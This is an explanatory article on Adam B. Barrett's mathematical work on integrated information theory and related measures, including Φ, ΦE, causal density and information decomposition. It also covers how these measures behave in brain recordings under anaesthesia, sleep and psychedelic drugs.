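# Adam B. Barrett on measures of integrated information and machine consciousness

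## Barrett's work and the theory it starts from

Adam B. Barrett is a mathematician at the University of Sussex who studies how consciousness relates to the dynamics of physical systems. Most of his research starts from integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's proposal that consciousness is the information a physical system holds as a whole, beyond what its parts hold separately. Tononi and his colleagues express the amount of consciousness as a number, Φ (phi). Barrett has helped devise related measures that researchers can calculate from recorded data, and he argues that Φ itself has no definite value for real physical systems.

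Barrett's work bears on claims about conscious machines because IIT is designed to apply to any physical system. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), who introduced version 3.0 of the theory in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, asked whether machines that recognise faces or answer difficult questions are approaching the human level of consciousness. They held that only a theory of what consciousness is could settle the matter. In their view, behaviour could not, because a network whose signals run only forwards, without loops, can do the same job as a conscious system and have no consciousness at all. If IIT is true and its formula works, a machine's consciousness can be calculated, but if the formula yields no value for a physical machine, that calculation is impossible until someone repairs the formula. Barrett has written little about AI directly, so most of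 what his work implies for machines is inferred from what he has written about physical systems in general.

He came to the subject from physics. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, then took a doctorate at Oxford with a 2006 thesis on M-theory, a proposed unification of the versions of string theory. In an undated interview, the University of Sussex's *Spotlight on Dr Adam Barrett*, he said that string theory had attracted him because it addressed fundamental questions, but that by the end of the doctorate he saw "a sort of brick wall" in the direction the field was taking. He looked for an equally fundamental problem in biology. Few people then worked on consciousness, so he spent 2007 and 2008 at Edinburgh working on the neural basis of learning and memory while reading the consciousness literature.

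Barrett joined neuroscientist Anil Seth's group at Sussex in June 2009. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a research fellowship there from 2013 to 2018, on consciousness as "neural dynamical complexity", and a visit of several months in 2014 to the Massimini laboratory in Milan, known for brain-stimulation experiments inspired by IIT. He is now associate professor in machine learning and data science, and the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science's *People* page lists him as one of four deputy directors under Seth. His home page, *Dr Adam B. Barrett*, also lists research on zero-growth economics and drought forecasting.

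Barrett has both praised and criticised IIT. In *Why We Need to Figure Out a Theory of Consciousness*, a 2018 article for general readers, he wrote that the theory was "not yet compelling to the informed mathematician" but "by far the most promising foundation" for work on the roots of consciousness.

### Differentiation and integration

*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to a hypothesis that Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998. Tononi and Edelman started from two features of every conscious experience, which they called differentiation and integration. Differentiation means that each experience is one of a vast number of possible ones, and integration means that each is a single whole. Oizumi and colleagues illustrate differentiation with the experience of pure darkness, which differs from the experience of any frame of any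 film. They illustrate integration with the word "SONO" in the middle of a blank page, because seeing it is not the sum of seeing "SO" and seeing "NO".

The two features are in tension in a physical system. A hundred lamps that flicker independently can form an enormous number of patterns, but nothing unites them. If one switch controls them all, they act as a unit but can form only two patterns. Tononi and Edelman proposed that the neural basis of consciousness combines both features to a high degree, and that a mathematical measure of this combination, dynamical complexity, would help explain why experience has the character it has.

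Their hypothesis did not give a sufficient condition for consciousness. Tononi added one in 2004 with the first version of IIT. The current version begins with six statements about experience, which its proponents call axioms: experience exists, and every experience exists for itself, is specific, is a whole, has definite borders and has structure. The proponents derive requirements on the physical basis of consciousness from these axioms. Barrett and his co-authors think exclusion, the axiom about definite borders, is the only one that is not obvious from introspection, but they find it a reasonable assumption.

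### Entropy, mutual information and the description of a system

To turn the intuition into a number, IIT and the measures related to it draw on a few standard ideas. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. The toss of a fair coin has one bit of entropy, and the toss of a two-headed coin has none.

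Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). The suit of a playing card has two bits of entropy, and knowing the colour removes one of them, so suit and colour share one bit. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) note in *Measuring Integrated Information* that mutual information is symmetric. A system's present state therefore carries as much information about its past, on average, as the past carries about the present.

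A partition divides a system into non-overlapping parts, such as neuron A in one part and neurons B and C in another. A system of three elements has four partitions and a system of ten has 115,974, which is one reason calculating Φ takes so long as systems grow.

Listing a system's elements or states requires a graining, which is a choice of units, time step and set of states. In a brain, the units could be neurons, each either firing or silent in each millisecond, or whole regions, with their average activity recorded every second.

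Dynamics are Markovian when the future depends only on the present state. A counter in snakes and ladders moves this way, since only its present square and the next throw of the dice matter. The position of a swinging pendulum is not Markovian by itself, because you also need an earlier position to know which way the pendulum is moving.

### Building Φ in IIT 3.0

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, set out the construction for the kind of systems IIT's proponents use as examples. These are small networks of logic gates with a finite number of states, which update in discrete time and have no memory beyond the present state.

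Suppose that such a system is now in state x, and call its state one step earlier X₀. The calculation begins by giving every possible past state the same probability. Multiplying this uniform distribution, U, by the probabilities with which each past state leads to each present one gives a joint distribution:

P(X₀, X₁) = P(X₁ | X₀) × U(X₀).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each past state in light of the present one:

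P(x₀ | x) = P(x₀, x) / Σ P(x′, x), with the sum over all past states x′.

The present state carries more information the more past states it excludes or makes improbable. Oizumi and colleagues give the example of an AND gate with three inputs, which switches on only if all three inputs were on. The inputs have eight possible past states, so the initial uncertainty is three bits. If the gate is on, only one past state remains possible and the uncertainty falls to zero. If the gate is off, seven remain possible and the uncertainty falls only to about 2.8 bits.

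So far the calculation concerns information and not integration. To measure integration, one splits the system into parts and repeats the calculation for each part by itself, using only that part's present state to infer its past. Multiplying the results treats the parts as independent. The gap between the distribution for the whole and this product is the information that the split destroys:

distance between P(X₀ | x) and ∏ P(M₀ᵏ | mᵏ),

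where Mᵏ is the k-th part and mᵏ is its present state. IIT 3.0 measures the gap by the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For on/off elements, the distance between two states is the number of elements in which they differ.

Two on/off elements, A and B, are enough to show the effect. Suppose each element copies the other's last state, and A is now on and B is off. The previous state must have been A off and B on. But A's present state alone gives no information about A's own past, because A copied B, and the same holds for B. The product of the parts therefore spreads the probability evenly over all four past states, and the distance is 1. If each element copies itself instead, the system's present state still fixes its past completely and, as before, carries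 two bits of information about it. But each part now fixes its own past unaided, so the distance is 0 and the system does not integrate the information.

A larger system can be partitioned in many ways, and the rule is to use the partition that loses the least information, sometimes called the "cruelest cut". If two of the mutually copying pairs sit side by side with no connection between them, a cut through either pair destroys information, but a cut between the pairs destroys none, so the four elements together score zero. The rule prevents separate things from counting as one just because each is integrated. The calculation is then done in the other direction, from the present state to the next one, and the smaller of the two results is kept.

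The last step is to choose the graining. If consciousness is a property of the system itself, its quantity cannot depend on how an observer describes the system. IIT therefore takes the minimum across partitions for each graining and defines Φ as the maximum of these minima across all grainings of space, time and states.

The full version of the theory, by Oizumi and colleagues, is more complex than this account. In it, subsets of elements as well as the whole system constrain past and future states. Each subset that does so irreducibly contributes what they call a concept, and Φ is calculated by comparing the entire constellation of concepts before and after a cut. The constellations are still built from the same kinds of probability distribution, including the equal probabilities for past states, and these are what Barrett and Mediano object to.

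### What IIT 4.0 changes

IIT 3.0 used a single quantity, Φ, both to locate a conscious system and to measure how much consciousness it had. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) use separate quantities for these two tasks.

The theory uses system integrated information, φs, to locate consciousness. φs measures how far a candidate system specifies its own past and future states as a whole. It is calculated across the partition that makes the least difference relative to the most that such a partition could make. A set of units qualifies as a substrate of consciousness only if its φs is higher than that of every overlapping set. In one example, a network of three units has a φs of 0.13, two of its units taken as a pair have 0.17, and one unit of that pair alone has 0.04. The pair is therefore the substrate, and the third unit is part of its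 surroundings.

A second stage of the calculation describes the experience. Within the substrate, each subset of units that irreducibly links a cause to an effect forms a "distinction", and overlaps between the causes and effects of distinctions form "relations". Together they make up the cause-effect structure, which, according to the theory, corresponds to the quality of the experience. IIT researchers have used such structures to argue that a grid-like network of neurons could account for the way visual space feels extended. Each distinction and relation has its own value of integrated information. In IIT 4.0, Φ denotes the sum of these values, called structure integrated information, and is still the theory's measure of the quantity of consciousness.

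Albantakis and colleagues replace the earth mover's distance with a measure that multiplies two factors: how far the system raises the probability of a state above chance, and how probable that state then is. Suppose a pair of on/off units can enter four states, each with a chance probability of one quarter. If the present state makes one of them certain, the information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. If it raises the probability of one only to one half, the information is ½ × log₂ 2 = ½. Uncertainty therefore lowers this measure more than it would lower an ordinary count of bits. Albantakis and colleagues chose the measure because, they argue, it is the only one that meets the requirements they derive from the axioms.

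The search for the best graining survives in the new version, and so does the assumption that all states are equally likely beforehand.

### What a system could do and what it does

That assumption determines what kind of property Φ is. Equal probabilities give weight to everything the system could do, although a real system visits some states more often than others and may never enter some of them. The alternative is to use the observed distribution, which is how often each state occurs when the system runs undisturbed. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, describe the difference between the two approaches as one between capacity and process.

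Measures of capacity and measures of process give different results for the pair of elements that copy each other. If both start in the off state, they stay off forever. A measure of capacity gives the four past states equal probabilities. The present state still excludes three of them, and the distance between whole and parts is still 1, so the pair has integrated information. A measure of process uses the observed distribution, which contains only one state. Its entropy is zero, so the present state has no uncertainty to reduce, and the pair has no integrated information. Proponents of IIT accept the first result. In their theory, inactive elements can contribute to consciousness because what matters is how the elements would respond in other states.

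Albantakis and colleagues also argue for equal probabilities on the grounds that an experience exists for the system that has it, so its quantity should not depend on statistics that an outside observer happens to collect. Barrett and Seth used observed statistics instead, and linked this choice to the psychologist William James, who regarded consciousness as a process. They acknowledged that the two approaches differ in degree. The version of Φ current in 2011 already depended on the system's dynamics as well as its capacity, and if a system visits all its states over a long recording, the observed frequencies reflect much of what it can do.

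The observed distribution is also more practical to use, because researchers can get it directly from a recording. They cannot get the distribution that would follow from equal probabilities in this way, because no brain passes through all its states equally often. They would need either to force the system into every state or to have a model of how each state leads to the next. Barrett and Seth therefore built their measures on the observed distribution, and they held that such measures could help to explain aspects of consciousness without being identical to it.

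## Measures that can be calculated from time series

A practical measure has to work from values recorded for each part of a system at regular intervals. Barrett and his colleagues have developed two main measures of this kind. Causal density reflects how well the parts of a system predict one another, and ΦE compares the information in the whole with the information in the parts.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

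Causal density starts from Granger causality, a technique from econometrics that compares two predictions of one variable. Take three brain regions, X, Y and Z. One regression predicts the present activity of X from the past of X and Z, and the other also uses the past of Y. If ε and ε′ are the errors of the two regressions, the Granger causality from Y to X, given Z, is

F(Y→X | Z) = ln [var(ε) / var(ε′)].

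If the past of Y adds nothing, the two variances are equal and F is zero. If it halves the error variance, F is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Transfer entropy expresses a similar idea in terms of information. It is the uncertainty about X that the past of Y removes, beyond what the pasts of X and Z remove already:

T(Y→X | Z) = H(X | past of X and Z) − H(X | past of X, Y and Z).

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that F = 2T when the variables jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. For a single variable X, the proof starts from the entropy of a Gaussian variable, H = ½ ln(2πe × variance), which depends only on the variance. The uncertainty left after a regression therefore depends only on the error variance. T is the difference between two such entropies, so it equals half the logarithm of the ratio of the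 error variances, which is half of F.

The result is useful because transfer entropy is often harder to estimate than regression errors. With Gaussian data, researchers can run two regressions and interpret the result as an amount of information. They also know how estimates of F vary by chance in large samples, so they can test whether a value differs significantly from zero. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses the equivalence to extend a result about Granger causality to transfer entropy. Real recordings are only approximately Gaussian, however, and Barnett and colleagues left open how the equivalence fails for non-Gaussian data.

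Despite its name, Granger causality measures prediction. If an unrecorded region drives Y and, a moment later, X, Y will help to predict X without acting on it. An experimenter can identify a system's physical causes unambiguously only by disturbing the system and observing the consequences.

### Groups of variables and causal density

A brain region in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan consists of many small volumes, each with its own time series. Applying Granger causality to whole regions therefore requires a single number for the combined size of several prediction errors. One option is the total variance, the sum of the errors' variances. The econometrician John Geweke proposed another in 1982, the generalized variance. This is the determinant of the residual covariance matrix, the table of the errors' variances and covariances.

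The two options differ when errors are correlated. Suppose two errors each have a variance of 1. Their total variance is 2 whatever the correlation r between them, but their generalized variance is 1 − r², which falls from 1 when the errors are uncorrelated to 0.19 when r is 0.9, because one error then largely repeats the other.

Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, argued for Geweke's version, which uses the determinant. F = 2T holds in general for groups only with this version. Its value also stays the same if the variables within a group are rescaled or linearly mixed. This matters for electroencephalography (EEG), where each scalp sensor picks up several sources in the brain at different strengths.

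The determinant version also has the advantage that it can be broken down by frequency. In 1,000 simulated systems, its average across frequencies differed from the overall value by a mean of 0.0005%, compared with about 8% for the version that uses total variance. Barrett and colleagues found the two versions about equally stable in simulations of eight-variable networks, although other researchers had suggested that determinants might be numerically unstable with many variables.

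Causal density is the average Granger causality over all ordered pairs of elements. For a system of n elements,

cd = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σ F(Xᵢ→Xⱼ | all other elements), with the sum over all i ≠ j.

Causal density is zero when elements are independent, because none helps to predict another. It is also zero when all elements behave identically, because each one's own past already contains whatever the others could add. It is high only when elements behave differently and still influence one another. IIT began from this same combination of differentiation and integration. In *Causal density and integrated information as measures of conscious level* (2011), Seth, Barrett and Barnett proposed causal density as a candidate measure of how conscious someone is.

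### ΦE and its regression version

ΦE keeps closer to IIT, because it compares a whole with its parts across a partition. Let X₀ be the state of the system at one time and X₁ its state one or more time steps later, and split the system into parts A and B. Barrett and Seth define the effective information across this split as

φ = I(X₀; X₁) − I(A₀; A₁) − I(B₀; B₁).

The first term is the information that the whole carries from one time to the other, and the other two are the information that each part carries about itself. All three terms use the observed distribution, so φ applies to continuous signals and to systems with a long memory. But the recording must be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same throughout.

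ΦE is the value of φ for the minimum information partition, the split across which the parts are most weakly linked. Barrett and Seth consider only splits into two parts, to save computing time. They choose the split with the lowest ratio of φ to the entropy of the lower-entropy part, then report φ itself for that split. If they minimized φ alone, they would nearly always separate a single element from the rest, since one element can share little information with anything.

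This normalisation can make ΦE unstable. In one simulated network of eight elements, two splits had almost the same normalised value, 0.0213 and 0.0218, but their values before normalisation were 0.127 and 0.097. With 3,000 data points, six of ten simulations gave a ΦE near the correct value, 0.127, and four gave one near 0.097. With 10,000 points, only four were near the correct value. Barrett and Seth also found that gradually weakening one connection could make ΦE jump. They doubted that such a number is a fundamental physical quantity because it depends on a partly arbitrary step.

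For Gaussian data, ΦE can be calculated from variances and covariances alone. Other data require the full probability distributions, which recordings are rarely long enough to estimate. Barrett and Seth therefore defined ΦAR, which replaces information with the errors of linear regressions that predict the past of the whole and of each part from the present. ΦAR equals ΦE when the system is Gaussian but can differ otherwise. When Barrett and Seth drove their test networks with strongly non-Gaussian noise, ΦAR stayed close to the ΦE of the Gaussian versions.

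### How ΦE becomes negative

A system of two units shows how the calculation works and where it goes wrong. At each step, each unit takes 0.4 times its own last value plus 0.4 times the other's, plus random noise with a variance of 1:

A₁ = 0.4A₀ + 0.4B₀ + noise,
B₁ = 0.4A₀ + 0.4B₀ + noise.

Only the sum of the two units carries information forward, since their difference is entirely new noise. The new sum is 0.8 times the old sum plus noise, so the old sum accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the new sum's variance. Gaussian variables with correlation r have mutual information −½ ln(1 − r²), so the whole carries −½ ln(0.36) = 0.511 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

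Suppose first that the noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B. The correlation between a unit's successive values is then 0.588, so each unit's present value carries 0.212 nats of information about its own next value. The amounts for the two units add up to 0.425 nats, so ΦE is 0.511 − 0.425 = 0.086 nats.

If the noise in the two units instead has a correlation of 0.9, as if a common source disturbed both, the whole still carries 0.511 nats. But A and B now have nearly the same value at any moment, so each can be used to predict the sum, and hence its own future, well. Each unit carries 0.479 nats, for a total of 0.958, so ΦE is −0.447.

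The parts cannot really hold more information than the whole. Their sum is too large because most of the information in A is also in B, and the formula subtracts it twice. Mediano and colleagues point out that a negative value makes little sense as an amount of integration but does make sense as a balance. A positive ΦE shows that the whole predicts better than the separate parts, while a negative one shows that shared information outweighs any such advantage, which may still exist. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* reports negative values in several sets of brain recordings.

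### A comparison of six measures

By 2018 researchers had proposed several other ways to compare a whole with its parts. Mediano, Seth and Barrett tested four of them, together with ΦE and causal density, on the same simulated networks with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. They always split each network into two parts of equal size, so that differences in the results would come from the measures.

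They began with the two-unit system above. The table shows the direction each measure moves as noise correlation rises. The figures, in nats, come from their formulas for correlations of 0 and 0.9.

| Measure | What it quantifies | Effect of more noise correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ΦE | Information in the whole minus the sum for the parts | Falls from 0.086 to −0.447 |
| Stochastic interaction | Extra uncertainty about the past when the parts are treated separately | Rises from 0.211 to 0.861 |
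| Integrated synergy (ψ) | Information about the future available only from the parts together | Falls from 0.193 to 0.016 |
| Decoder-based (Φ*) | Information lost by a decoder that ignores links between the parts | Falls towards 0 |
| Geometric (ΦG) | Distance to the closest model without connections between the parts | None |
| Causal density, as transfer entropy | Average information flow between units | Falls from 0.106 to 0.015 |

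Noise from a common source makes units behave alike without any interaction between them, so a measure of both integration and differentiation should fall as this noise grows and rise as the coupling between units strengthens. Integrated synergy, Φ* and causal density behaved this way in the two-unit system. Stochastic interaction rose mainly with the noise, while ΦG rose with the coupling and was unaffected by the noise.

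Mediano and colleagues then connected eight units in six ways: a one-way ring, a two-way ring, a ring with two long-range shortcuts, a fully connected network, and two networks that Barrett and Seth had optimised for high ΦE. The fully connected network scored lowest on all six measures. The one-way ring scored highest on four, and one of the optimised networks scored highest on the other two, stochastic interaction and causal density. The one-way ring scored lowest on a standard index of "small-world" structure, which is higher for networks with local clusters joined by short paths. A network with complicated wiring therefore need not score highly on these measures.

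The overall strength of the connections also affects such rankings. In Barrett and Seth's earlier simulations, every connection in the rings had a weight of 0.25. ΦE was 0.128 for the two-way ring and 0.065 for the one-way ring, but the two-way ring had twice as many connections. When Mediano and colleagues scaled all their networks to the same overall coupling strength, the one-way ring had the higher ΦE.

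In a last set of simulations, they generated random networks with varying connection density and noise correlation. They expected a good measure to peak when the average correlation between units was moderate, with the units neither independent nor uniform. Integrated synergy, Φ*, ΦG and causal density peaked there. Stochastic interaction mostly rose with average correlation, while ΦE mostly fell.

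No two measures agreed across all the tests. Mediano and colleagues recommended further work on integrated synergy, Φ* and causal density, and described the behaviour of ΦE as erratic. They tested only linear Gaussian systems, so the ranking could change in systems with discrete states or nonlinear dynamics. They also warned against treating any measure as an approximation to the Φ of IIT, because the measures differ so much even in small, simple systems.

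### Separating redundancy from synergy

The negative values of ΦE arise because one number combines two opposite effects. Partial information decomposition, a framework that Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced, separates them. It divides the information that two sources, Y and Z, provide about a target X into four components:

I(X; Y, Z) = unique to Y + unique to Z + redundancy + synergy.

Two sources, Y and Z, can provide redundant information about X, which is available from either source, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. Suppose X is on when exactly one of Y and Z is on. Neither source alone gives any information about X, but together they determine it, so all the information is synergistic. If Y and Z are copies of X, all the information is redundant.

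Standard information theory supplies only three equations for these four unknowns. The difference between synergy and redundancy is fixed, but their separate sizes are not, so one has to add a definition of redundancy or of one of the other components. Several definitions were in circulation when Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, examined Gaussian systems. He proved that, if the target is a single variable, three of the main proposals reduce to the same rule:

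redundancy = the smaller of I(X; Y) and I(X; Z).

The proposals agree because in all of them redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target, regardless of how the sources relate to each other. The weaker source then has no unique information, and synergy is the information it adds once the stronger source is known.

Barrett found that synergy is common even in these simple systems. A source can contribute synergy even if it is uncorrelated with the target. Suppose a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of a room and the heat of a nearby lamp. Knowing only whether the lamp is on gives no information about the room's temperature, but it helps to correct the thermometer's reading.

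The rule has the odd consequence that uncorrelated sources can be redundant. Suppose that Y and Z are uncorrelated with each other and each has a correlation of 0.5 with X. Each source provides 0.144 nats about X, and together they provide 0.347. The rule gives a redundancy of 0.144 nats and a synergy of 0.203. Setting the redundancy to zero, on the view that independent sources cannot be redundant, also satisfies the three equations and gives a synergy of 0.059.

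### Integrated information decomposition

ΦE concerns several units in the past and several in the future, but partial information decomposition allows only one target. In *Beyond integrated information*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2019) extended it to several targets. Their framework, integrated information decomposition, treats information in two units as redundant, unique to one unit, unique to the other or synergistic. Information can take any of these four forms in the past and any of them in the future, which gives 16 components. For instance, information that was present only in unit A may later be present in both units, or only in their combination.

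In *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) used three systems of two on/off units, A and B, to show that a single number can leave out differences between systems. In the first, A is random and B copies A's previous state. In the second, A is on if exactly one unit was on before, and B is random. In the third, both units change at random, but the number of units that are on stays odd if it was odd and even if it was even.

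ΦE is one bit in all three systems. In the copying system, that bit moves from one unit to the other. In the second system, it starts in the combination of units and ends up in A alone. In the third, it is in the combination both before and after. Transfer entropy between the units is zero in the third system, so causal density is also zero, although the system as a whole carries one bit forward.

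The decomposition also identifies the source of the negative values. The information that A carries about its own future includes the component that is redundant in both past and future, and so does the information that B carries about its future. The whole contains this component once and ΦE subtracts it twice. The version of the framework that appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 includes a corrected measure, ΦR, which adds it back:

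ΦR = ΦE + information redundant in both past and future.

ΦR consists of the information that moves between units and all the information that is synergistic in the past, the future or both. It can be negative only if the chosen definition of redundancy makes some of these components negative.

One way to apply the correction to the two-unit system with coupling weights of 0.4 is to extend Barrett's rule and set the redundancy to the smallest mutual information between any unit's past and any unit's future. In this system all four values are 0.212 nats with uncorrelated noise and 0.479 nats with a noise correlation of 0.9. ΦR is then 0.298 in the first case and 0.032 in the second. It stays positive and, like integrated synergy and causal density, falls as the noise makes the units more alike.

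These figures depend on the choice of the extended rule. For two units, information theory and the ordinary decomposition supply 15 equations for the 16 components, and the framework does not specify the remaining equation. Barrett's proof does not determine which rule to choose, because it covers a single target variable and he showed that the argument fails in general for several. Researchers who analyse the same recording with different definitions can therefore obtain different values of ΦR.

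### Causal emergence

Synergy can also be used to define emergence, the idea that a large-scale feature of a system can have an influence that none of its parts has alone. Fernando Rosas and colleagues, including Barrett, developed this definition in *Reconciling emergences* (2020). They count a feature as causally emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no single part predicts. When the data come from observation alone, "causal" has the same sense here as in Granger causality.

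They distinguish two forms: downward causation, in which the feature predicts the future of individual parts, and causal decoupling, in which it predicts only the future of the collective. The on/off systems above give an example of each if the feature V is whether the number of active units is odd or even. In the second system, V determines the next state of unit A, which neither unit predicts alone. In the last system, V determines only its own next value and gives no information about either unit separately.

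Calculating synergy directly becomes impractical in large systems, so Rosas and colleagues derived a simpler test:

Ψ = I(V₀; V₁) − Σ I(Xᵢ₀; V₁), with the sum over all parts Xᵢ.

If Ψ is positive, the feature predicts its own future better than the sum of the parts' separate contributions does, and it is causally emergent. Ψ was positive in tests on moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, on the centre of a simulated flock of birds, and on brain signals related to movement in macaques.

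Ψ contains only mutual information, so it can be calculated without a definition of redundancy. But the sum over parts counts shared information repeatedly, as ΦE does, and in a system with many similar parts this can make Ψ negative even if V is emergent. A positive value is therefore evidence of emergence, but a negative value is inconclusive.

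## What the measures show in brain recordings

If consciousness depends on integrated information, measures of integration should fall when people lose consciousness. Barrett and his colleagues have tested this in people under anaesthesia. They have also studied the diversity of brain activity during anaesthesia, sleep and psychedelic states.

### Granger causality under propofol

In *Granger Causality Analysis of Steady-State Electroencephalographic Signals during Propofol-Induced Anaesthesia* (2012), Barrett, Murphy and colleagues analysed EEG from seven people at rest and after the anaesthetic propofol had made them unresponsive to commands. They estimated activity in the anterior and posterior cingulate cortex and calculated how much each region's past activity helped to predict the other's.

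Granger causality requires a stationary recording, but the statistics of EEG drift over time, so the researchers cut the recordings into two-second segments. In segments this short, an extra predictor seems to improve prediction a little even when it is irrelevant. To estimate this bias, they paired segments recorded at different times in the two regions, so that neither could really predict the other. They then subtracted the average result for 1,000 such pairs.

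Granger causality between the front and back regions rose when people lost consciousness. Across all frequencies up to 40 Hz, the increase was significant in four of the seven people in each direction, and nobody showed a significant decrease. The most consistent change was from front to back at 25–40 Hz, where six people showed an increase, although three of these increases were significant only before correction for multiple tests. The researchers tested each person separately and gave no standardised effect size.

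They acknowledged that the result appeared to challenge theories based on integrated information and causal density, but suggested two ways to reconcile it with those theories. The regions might have become too tightly coupled, as in a generalised epileptic seizure, so that integration increased at the expense of differentiation. Or the link between these two regions might have strengthened while connections across the rest of the brain broke down. A recording of two regions cannot rule this out, and an unrecorded region that drives both could also affect the result. A 2018 study that Barrett co-authored linked loss of consciousness to "hyper-correlated gamma-band activity" in anaesthetised macaques and sleeping humans, which supports the idea of excessive coupling.

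In *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram*, Pullon, Yan and colleagues (2020) found the opposite change with the same drug. They recorded from electrodes across the scalp while 16 adults slowly lost and regained responsiveness. Granger causality fell abruptly across the head at about the point when people stopped responding. In the slowest frequency band, the median fell from 0.15 two minutes before that point to 0.06. Their participants performed tasks while awake, whereas those in the 2012 study rested. Scalp recordings also contain a different mixture of sources than the signals estimated for the two regions in the 2012 study. Either difference could help explain the conflict.

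Measures closer to Φ are also expected to fall with loss of consciousness, but the results are mixed. In *The strength of weak integrated information theory*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022) wrote that direct evidence that such measures follow the level of consciousness was scarce. ΦR fell with loss of consciousness in fMRI recordings, and the decoder-based measure Φ* fell in recordings from electrodes within the brain. But one EEG study found that Φ* fell in only one frequency band and rose in all the others. *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information* reports that, in rats, the anaesthetics propofol and sevoflurane raised some measures of integrated information while lowering the diversity of the signals.

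### Signal diversity under anaesthesia

The more consistent results come from studies led by Michael Schartner, who was a doctoral student at Sussex. They mostly measure diversity, which corresponds to differentiation, rather than integrated information. Their main measure is Lempel-Ziv complexity. A compression algorithm reads a binary string from left to right and cuts it whenever it reaches a sequence it has not yet listed, and the complexity is the number of pieces. The string 0100011011 gives six pieces (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11), while ten zeros give only four (0, 00, 000, 0000).

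To apply the measure to EEG, the researchers write 1 whenever a channel's amplitude is above its average and 0 otherwise. They join the digits from all channels, moment by moment, into one string. They then divide the string's complexity by the complexity of the same digits in random order, so a completely random recording scores 1.

Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, reanalysed the recordings of the seven people whose Granger causality Barrett and his co-authors had studied. They used ten-second segments from 25 electrodes spread over the scalp. Lempel-Ziv complexity was lower under anaesthesia than at rest in all seven people. In six of them the effect size, Cohen's d, was above 0.8, which means that the person's average scores for the two states differed by more than 0.8 standard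 deviations, where the standard deviation measures variation between segments from that same person.

Two related measures, which quantify how much the set of active channels or the set of synchronised channels varies over time, also fell. For each of the three measures, a single threshold separated waking from unconsciousness in all seven people. Schartner and his colleagues found the thresholds using these same people, so the results do not show how accurately the measures would classify new patients.

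Anaesthesia also produces slow waves in the EEG, which could by themselves make the signal less diverse. The researchers therefore compared each recording with artificial signals that had the same mixture of frequencies but scrambled timing, and the difference in diversity between waking and anaesthesia remained. However, the proportion of slow waves separated the two states about as well as the diversity measures did, although it was poor at distinguishing mild sedation from waking.

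A high score does not require integration. Lempel-Ziv complexity, for example, would be high if each electrode recorded an isolated source with its own chaotic activity. Schartner and colleagues argued that this is unlikely in a real cortex, because its regions receive strong input from deeper structures and probably need some integration to produce varied activity. They therefore cautiously suggested that their measures may also correlate with integration, but they did not measure integration separately.

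### Sleep and psychedelic states

Sleep is a useful comparison because people in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep hardly respond to the world but often have vivid dreams. In *Global and local complexity of intracranial EEG decreases during NREM sleep*, Schartner, Pigorini and colleagues (2017) applied the same three measures to recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of ten people with epilepsy. All three fell substantially in every participant during non-REM sleep early in the night and partly recovered in non-REM sleep later on. Their values in REM sleep were similar to those in waking rest, which suggests that the measures do not simply follow responsiveness.

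Later work complicates this interpretation. According to the review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, studies consistently find lower complexity in non-REM sleep than in waking, but disagree about REM sleep, which some find lower than waking and others find similar to it. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* (2023) reports that the measure did not seem to depend on whether sleepers were dreaming. The measure may therefore reflect physiological features of each sleep stage as well as, or instead of, consciousness.

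Psychedelic drugs change experience without removing consciousness. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, compared psilocybin, LSD and a low dose of ketamine with placebo. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The clearest changes were in the Lempel-Ziv complexity of single channels, which captures variety over time but not between regions:

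| Drug | Participants | Higher than on placebo | Higher with d above 0.7 | Group p-value, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | 14 | 12 | 8 | 0.134 |
| Ketamine | 19 | 17 | 14 | 0.002 |
| LSD | 15 | 15 | 14 | below 0.001 |

These were the first scores on such measures to exceed those of normal waking. The increases for ketamine and LSD remained significant at group level after the researchers controlled for changes in the frequency mix, but no individual's effect size (d) then exceeded 0.7. Much of the large effect in individuals therefore came from changes in frequency. Phase coherence, a measure of synchrony between regions, did not change significantly under any of the drugs.

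With ketamine and psilocybin, people whose signal diversity rose more also tended to report more intense experiences, with correlations above 0.5. With LSD, only a rating that participants gave in the scanner correlated this strongly with the rise in diversity. The researchers called these correlations exploratory because they calculated many of them in small samples without correcting for multiple comparisons. They also advised caution about describing the psychedelic state as a "higher" level of consciousness. *Exploring flicker light mechanisms* found no evidence of a relation between MEG signal diversity and experience when flashing light and white noise induced the altered state.

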